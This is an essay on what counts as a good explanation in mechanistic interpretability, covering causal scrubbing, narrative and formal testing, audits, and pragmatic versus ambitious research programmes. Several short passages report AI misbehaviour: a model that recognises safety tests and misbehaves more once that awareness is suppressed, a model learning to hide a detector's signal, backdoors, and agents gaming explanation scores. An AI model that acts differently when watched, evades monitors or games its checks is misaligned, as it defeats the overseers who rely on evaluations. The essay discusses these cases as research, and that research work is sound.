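Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Peter Lipton, one of its main defenders, distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding. The inference is interesting only if lovelier explanations also tend to be likelier.

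Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. For example, before 2024, a researcher who chose the better of the two published accounts of the group-operation networks would have missed the structure that explained both. Inference to the best explanation is safer when researchers have searched widely for rival explanations and are allowed to conclude that none is good enough.

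People also disagree about which features make an explanation good, and whether those features indicate truth. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, compares lists from philosophy and psychology and finds that authors use the same word for different things. For example, Lipton's "precision" is about fitting the evidence, while Stathis Psillos's is about causes. Van Fraassen counts consistency and agreement with the data as reasons to believe a theory, but classes simplicity and unification as pragmatic reasons to use it, whether or not it is true. The network with two copies of the same bit supports this caution about simplicity, because the two simplest explanations that were perfect on ordinary inputs were both wrong.

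A feeling of understanding is even weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. In the 1950s, George Gamow suggested that amino acids line up to form a protein by fitting into holes in DNA, and James Watson adapted the idea to RNA. Machamer and colleagues point out that this idea made protein synthesis intelligible even though it was false. Biologists gave it up partly because the RNA they were studying was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly, so holes in that RNA could hardly have produced the different proteins those species make.

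J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is often a product of overconfidence and hindsight, and that philosophers should not treat it as a sign of a correct explanation. In the same year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write out step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their understanding of devices more than that of film plots, and visible parts seemed to strengthen the illusion.

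These experiments did not use diagrams of neural networks, but a diagram with labelled heads does make the parts visible. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also suggests an easy check. A reader who feels that they understand a circuit can try to write down what each head will do on a new prompt before seeing the result of the experiment.

### Is a narrative a real explanation?

Hempel and Oppenheim would say that a narrative explains only to the extent that it points to laws it leaves out. William Dray disagreed in 1957, using his own car as an example. A mechanic explains the car's seized engine by tracing it to an oil leak. The oil drained away, the pistons ran dry, and friction and heat stopped them moving. There is no law that leaks are followed by seizures, and the explanation doesn't need one, because each step makes the next one understandable.

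Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, has more recently defended narrative as a way of ordering evidence in science. A scientist can use a narrative to show how very different kinds of events, measurements and background conditions fit together in a particular case. Historical sciences such as geology rely on this, since many of the events they study happened only once.

The account of the name movers similarly combines several kinds of evidence. The order of its steps also predicts which changes should and should not pass from one head to another.

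This is a good defence of narrative as a form, and I see no reason to think words and diagrams are inherently less explanatory than equations.

But a geologist can't rerun an ice age, whereas anyone with the weights can rerun GPT-2 small as often as they like and change any step. There is therefore much less excuse for leaving a link in the story untested.

### A list of virtues for interpretability

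Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on these debates to define their field. In their view, a valid mechanistic explanation has four properties:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that chooses words or calls tools.
- Ontic: it refers to real things inside the network, not convenient fictions.
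- Causal-mechanistic: it traces a continuous chain of causes from start to finish.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, which is what most circuit scores measure. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The stricter standard is the right one for a realist, but it requires a way to translate activations into steps, which raises the problem of flexible maps again. They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, but even if it does, the available tests may not identify it.

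They accept that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Craver says much the same about biology, and adds that once we fix the question, whether a fact is relevant to it is an objective matter.

A valid explanation can still be a poor one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the virtues that should decide between valid explanations.

| Source | Virtues |
|---|---|
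| Bayesian accounts | Accuracy on known data, narrow and risky predictions, prior plausibility, explaining several observations together |
| Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity, success on new data |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Falsifiability, being hard to vary |
| Law-based accounts | Appeal to general principles |

They give most of these a formula. Co-explanation, for instance, measures how much better an explanation $E$ predicts the observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together than one at a time:

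$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½. If it treats them as independent, the probability of both is ¼ and the score is 0. If it attributes them to a shared cause that makes them always occur together, the probability of both is ½ and the score is 1 bit.

"Hard to vary" is Deutsch's idea. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter makes a testable prediction, but we could replace Demeter with another god and predict exactly the same thing. In the explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail does some work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves

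$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}.$$

If we measure both terms in bits, the formula is description length with the sign reversed, so it adds less to the compression approach than its name suggests. It also compares an explanation only with its close variants. Two very different explanations of a network can both be hard to vary, and the formula then gives no reason to prefer either.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the full list to rate four methods. Clustering inputs or activations is falsifiable and compresses the data, but it identifies no causes. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and falsifiability. However, some features have little effect on the output and so act as free parameters, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits are causal and testable but do poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually study one task at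 a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs as the most promising, because they take many of the virtues into account at once.

These ratings are Jaburi and Ayonrinde's judgements, made using their own rubric, and both have a stake in the result because Jaburi worked on compact proofs and Ayonrinde on description length for autoencoders. Their criticism of circuits is still fair. They compare some current work to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact, and they want more research on principles that hold across tasks and networks.

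### From an effect to a role

The virtues are for comparing finished explanations. Hu and colleagues ask which conclusions each kind of evidence supports along the way. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, and then give five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
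3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Distinguish the roles of separate parts from the way those parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice of unit.

An example from songbirds illustrates the third principle. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits further along, so its effect on singing didn't show that the region itself helps to produce the song.

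Silencing the finch's brain region had a misleadingly large effect. Backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the opposite error, because they compensate when another part is removed and make the effect of removing it too small. In both cases, the measured effect combines what the part does with how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform, and predicting where and when the effect of a change should appear and what should stay the same.

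An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Each side could evidently maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Experiments on one side alone would not have shown this. Testing for backups in a neural network likewise requires silencing components both separately and together.

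The fifth principle can change what counts as the explanation. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. A list of heads would then describe only one network at one time, so the algorithm would be the better candidate for a general explanation. The principles can show which question a study has left open, but they don't include thresholds for how much evidence is enough to answer it.

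### Do the theories match the methods?

Each philosophical theory of explanation seems to correspond to a method for testing circuits: intervention to causal scrubbing, unification to compression, deduction to proofs, and mechanism to narratives. These pairings are a helpful first guide, but none is a close match.

Causal scrubbing intervenes on the network, but only with swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Woodward's theory is mainly about changes that make a difference. The hypothesis that everything matters, for example, gets a perfect scrubbing score even though it doesn't specify what would happen if something changed. Interchange interventions fit Woodward's theory much better, because they test whether a change produces the new answer that the hypothesis predicts.

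Kitcher wanted unification to give scientists patterns of reasoning they could reuse. Compression resembles unification when one short description covers many behaviours. But researchers usually compress a record of one network on one set of data, and the shortest code for that record may contain nothing that applies to other networks or data. It also may not be an argument that anyone could follow.

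A compact proof is a deduction, but its premises are the weights of one network and some mathematics, not the empirical laws that Hempel and Oppenheim required. Its conclusion is a bound on average performance, which doesn't explain why the network wrote "Mary" on a particular occasion. Running the network on every input also proves a bound, and a tighter one. A compact proof is interesting because it is short, but the deductive theory has no requirement about length.

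A narrative can describe a mechanism, but a word like "inhibit" can hide a gap in the description. Causal abstraction, a formal theory, comes closer than most narratives to meeting the mechanists' demand that every step be accounted for, because it requires the network and the algorithm to agree on each intermediate variable. Machamer and colleagues allow that a biologist can write a mechanism as an algorithm and run it on a computer. Their theory therefore gives no reason to prefer words to formulas, but it does give a reason to reject any account that leaves out what the parts do.

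## Can narrative and formal methods be combined?

A good explanation has to describe what the parts of a network do, and it has to survive tests that could have shown it to be wrong. Narrative methods are better at the first and formal methods at the second, so it makes sense to use both. The order matters, because a test is weaker evidence if the researcher chose it after seeing the results. A combined procedure could have seven steps, each of which loses something:

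1. Explore the network with patching, attention patterns and examples until a candidate account emerges. This favours mechanisms that are easy to notice.
2. State the account as a graph that predicts what each intervention will do. Any part of the story that makes no difference to the predictions drops out.
3. Choose the test, the pass mark and the null model. The researcher then can't switch to a better test that comes to mind later without starting again.
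4. Score the account on fresh data. A single number hides which inputs went wrong.
5. Search for inputs on which the account fails. Nobody can search everywhere, so finding no failures is only modest evidence.
6. Revise the account and return to step 2 with new data. Repeated revision can fit the account to the score instead of the network.
7. Report the scope of the account and the rivals that survive. The result is longer and less memorable than the original story.

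Redwood's refinement of the induction account is a real example of the middle steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a small language model has to choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The key" or "The key to the cabinets". Unknown to the researcher, its preference for "have" is roughly

$$A + 3B,$$

and it writes "have" when the total is positive. Head $A$ gives +1 if the noun nearest the verb is plural and −1 if it is singular. Head $B$ does the same for the first noun, but gives 0 if there is only one noun. Other parts of the network add small amounts that occasionally change the answer.

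The researcher explores with one-noun phrases and finds that patching $A$ changes the verb but patching $B$ does not. The first account is therefore that $A$ detects whether the subject is plural and passes this to the output, and that nothing else affects the verb. If this account is right, giving $A$ the value it had on another phrase will make the verb match that phrase's subject.

For the test, the researcher writes 400 new phrases, half with one noun and half with two, and sets a pass mark of 90%. Each swap uses a phrase of the same kind whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. As a null model, the researcher repeats the whole search and test on 20 networks with random weights. These networks get about half of the predictions right because there are only two possible verbs.

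| Swap | First account | Second account, new phrases |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, one noun | 188 of 200 correct | 189 of 200 correct |
| $A$, two nouns | 4 of 200 | 98 of 100 |
| $B$, two nouns | Not tested | 97 of 100 |
| Total | 48% | 96% |

The first account does no better than the random networks, so the researcher goes back to exploring. Nearly all the failures are on phrases with two nouns, and patching other heads on those phrases leads the researcher to $B$. In the second account, $A$ registers the nearest noun, $B$ registers the subject whenever another noun separates it from the verb, and $B$ outweighs $A$. With two nouns, changing $A$ should not affect the verb, while changing $B$ should reverse it. This account scores 96% on 400 new phrases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98%. The best of the 20 random networks scores 57%, so the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

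The researcher then looks for failures by trying "Near the cabinets, the key". Here the subject is next to the verb, so according to the second account $B$ should be inactive and the network should write "has". But $A$ gives −1 and $B$ gives +1, so the total is 2 and the network writes "have". The same thing happens on 46 of 50 similar phrases. $B$ evidently registers the first noun, whether or not it is the subject.

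A third account replaces "subject" with "first noun", and the researcher tests it on another new set that includes opening phrases. If it passes, the researcher should limit the claim to this model and to phrases with one or two nouns. The researcher should also report that swapping the output of $B$ can't show whether $B$ finds the first noun by its position or relies on an earlier head to mark it.

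### Labels and lucky scores

The second account scored 96% with a wrong label. In all 400 phrases the first noun was also the subject, so "subject" and "first noun" sorted the phrases into the same two groups. A program that checks the predictions uses only the groups, so it would give both labels the same score. Fresh data didn't expose the mistake, because the new phrases were of the same kinds as the old ones. The researcher found it by thinking about what "subject" means and writing a phrase in which the subject doesn't come first. This is a good reason to keep the narrative after formalising it, since researchers can use its wording to think of tests they wouldn't get from the graph.

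Testing an account on fresh data protects against passing by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and an account is correct for 88% of all phrases. On a sample of 400, it has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the researcher tries ten such accounts and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly three in four. The usual remedy is to revise on one set of phrases and test on another only after the revisions are finished. The second set works only once, because a researcher who revises again after seeing the result is fitting the account to that set too.

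### Reporting rules and audits

The reporting rules in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cover much of this procedure, including the null models and the rival explanations that survive testing. They don't apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Researchers also don't have to write out the paper's formulas, as long as they could say which questions they asked, which explanations they allowed and how they measured error.

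The paper argues that this needn't take much computation. Researchers can usually analyse a finished model without retraining it, and they can estimate uncertainty from stored activations. Some null models, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer or resetting a single block, take no more than one extra run of the network. The argument is convincing for simple measurements, but when the null has to include the search, as in the worked example, 20 null models make the job about 21 times as long. Twenty is also a bare minimum, because if even one of them matched the real result, the p-value would rise to 2/21, or 9.5%.

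*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that people other than the original researchers check explanations. It describes a hypothetical study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching to identify the components responsible. Auditors confirm that the altered descriptions are realistic, rerun the code and reproduce the main results. But they notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the central claim.

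For example, suppose patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 40% and that of "non-urgent" from 10% to 20%, while lowering the probability of irrelevant words. The study's measure doubles, but "urgent" is still twice as likely as "non-urgent", so the component has not affected the choice between them. A checklist that covered only whether the study had used causal interventions would not have revealed this.

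The same criticism applies to the paper's trial of its checklist on a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit. A language model checked the explanation and found evidence for eight of the ten points. But it judged only the text and reran no experiments, so it would have given a false report of a control experiment the same credit as a true one.

For this reason, the paper treats checklists as a minimum and puts more weight on continuing review. It proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and partial results, and use them to improve the guidelines. The platform would also record what each claim depends on and warn people who follow a claim if someone refuted one of its assumptions. The platform is still a proposal, and its success would depend on researchers doing checking work that currently earns them little credit.

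### Judging explanations by their uses

An explanation could pass an audit and still be useless, so some researchers would judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them.

Buck Shlegeris proposed a combination after Redwood's work on causal scrubbing. Researchers would use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, then use a practical task to decide whether the search had succeeded. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely by the quality of their answers. In the worked example, the researcher could use the swap score to choose an account, then check whether it helps to find phrases that the network gets wrong. The third account does, because it predicts "have" after "Near the cabinets, the key", while the first two predict no such mistake. The search didn't optimise for finding mistakes, so success at finding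 them is better evidence for an account than a slightly higher swap score.

Redwood soon gave up on interpretability. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that this was partly because explanations they had believed scored poorly. Another reason was Greenblatt's unpublished study of how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Greenblatt picked this behaviour because it made a large difference to the loss, not because it looked easy to explain. The models used many small rules, some of which adjusted the effects of others, and Greenblatt found no obvious way to reproduce their choices except by training another model. Greenblatt concluded that an experiment can correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour and still mislead researchers into thinking it is the main one.

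Shlegeris and Greenblatt also looked for safety problems that only detailed explanations could solve, but they usually found an easier way to solve them. When they tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), simple baselines beat more sophisticated methods, including some related to causal scrubbing. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability, though he believes such research may be valuable for reasons other than Redwood's original ones. Their experience is a good reason to try simple methods first, but it is weaker evidence about what interpretability can achieve, since it comes from one group's work on small models and readers can't check the study of "is" and "was".

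*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations. In hindsight, the team felt it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or how a given error affected the usefulness of the features. It learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

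The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in existing safety tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could correct a misleading test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that research should aim at measurable tasks connected to safety.

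DeepMind's team calls such a task a proxy task, because success at it should indicate progress towards a larger goal. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it. The combined procedure requires the same kind of prediction, so the pragmatic approach can still involve explanation. The team warns that proxies can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss the lies that matter.

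Tests of usefulness also need a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of practical success can produce false discoveries like any other test. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing any large direction might disturb the model enough to make it misbehave. If removing random directions of the same size also raised the rate to 8%, the result would not show that the chosen direction had anything to do with recognising tests. DeepMind's team calls separating intended effects from side effects a core difficulty.

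*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* adds that someone still has to define success. People who say a method "works" may have tested it on a benchmark that doesn't resemble the situations where they plan to use it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could become part of model evaluation, for instance by tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause so that developers can fix it. But they say this depends on whether the explanations can be trusted, so the explanations still need to be tested.

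### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Programmers without one often print a few values and guess the rest, which can take many experiments and mislead them. Understanding should also last longer than a quick fix. Someone who repairs software by changing settings at random doesn't know when the repair will stop working, and the same is true of a safety method that works for unknown reasons.

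Gao disputes the idea that this kind of research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity its written description predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much performance the model loses. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones and can make progress by moving to stricter ones. Gao admits that this creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier one. Shlegeris had similarly suggested that few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

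Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons as evidence of progress. The indirect-object circuit, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, as Gao partly concedes, because the small circuits come from models the researchers trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

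One commenter objected that no person could fully understand a model, because it contains too much detail. Even answering a single question would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter added that if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, it is hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that simple methods stop working when people rely on them too heavily. For example, if developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, the model may learn to hide the signal, and a deeper understanding might reveal what had changed.

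*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding could conceivably give a guarantee that a model honestly reports its beliefs. It sees no equivalent for pragmatic work, which might only strengthen existing safety strategies. The two goals do differ in this way, but so far no explanation of a large model comes close to supporting such a guarantee.

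Whether we can fully understand a network depends partly on whether it has parts that can be treated as units. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are less hopeful. A biologist can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached and interact much more with each other than with anything else. They suspect that networks have no comparable unit, so any description simpler than the individual calculations would leave out a lot.

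Whether to accept a particular explanation depends less on the choice between these goals than on what someone wants to claim. A practical test with good controls is enough to show that removing a direction reduces a behaviour, but it can't establish that the model has no other way of producing that behaviour. For that stronger claim, the most important thing to test is what the explanation leaves out.

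### Explanations written by AI systems

AI agents can now carry out some interpretability investigations, and other systems translate a model's activations directly into words. One way to score the results is by prediction. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes predictive concept decoders, in which one network reduces a model's activations to 16 concepts and a second network has to predict the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents this work as a response to both the pragmatic and the ambitious programmes, and argues that each gets something right and misses something.

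Barez proposes scoring explanations by whether they help experts catch more errors. He argues that accurate prediction isn't enough, because a system trained for it might write explanations that sound right but don't help anyone notice a mistake. In his example, a medical model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, and the explanation shows that the model relied on how common the condition is in the patient's age group. The doctor knows this patient belongs to a smaller group in which that assumption fails, and can correct the model. By this standard, an explanation that persuades a doctor to trust a wrong answer has failed, even if the doctor finds it satisfying.

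This is a sensible measure of usefulness, but not of whether the explanation is true. Any mention of iron deficiency might make the doctor reconsider, even if the model had relied on something else. A fair trial would therefore give a control group of doctors plausible explanations written without access to the model's internals. If that group caught just as many errors, the internal evidence would have added nothing. Barez's paper is a research agenda, so it has no results on this yet.

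*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that systems that put activations into words can invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that readers can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites evidence that automatic labelling can also produce features that seem meaningful even in a network with random weights, so it recommends checking labels against null models and with interventions.

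Formal tests become more necessary when agents can generate explanations quickly. A person who spends months on one circuit may propose a handful of accounts, but an agent can generate a thousand in an afternoon. If all of them were false and a test wrongly accepted 5%, about 50 would pass, each with a fluent description. Human readers would have little chance of sorting them by judgement, particularly since language models can reproduce published accounts from their training data.

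An agent that searches for explanations with high scores will also find the score's weaknesses. Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a perfect score when errors on different inputs cancel out, and this is much more likely to happen in thousands of attempts than in one. The agent should therefore not have access to the final test, which should be of a different kind from the score used in the search. For a circuit, the test could be a set of interventions that another person designed to distinguish the agent's explanation from the closest alternatives, run on a network whose mechanism nobody has published.
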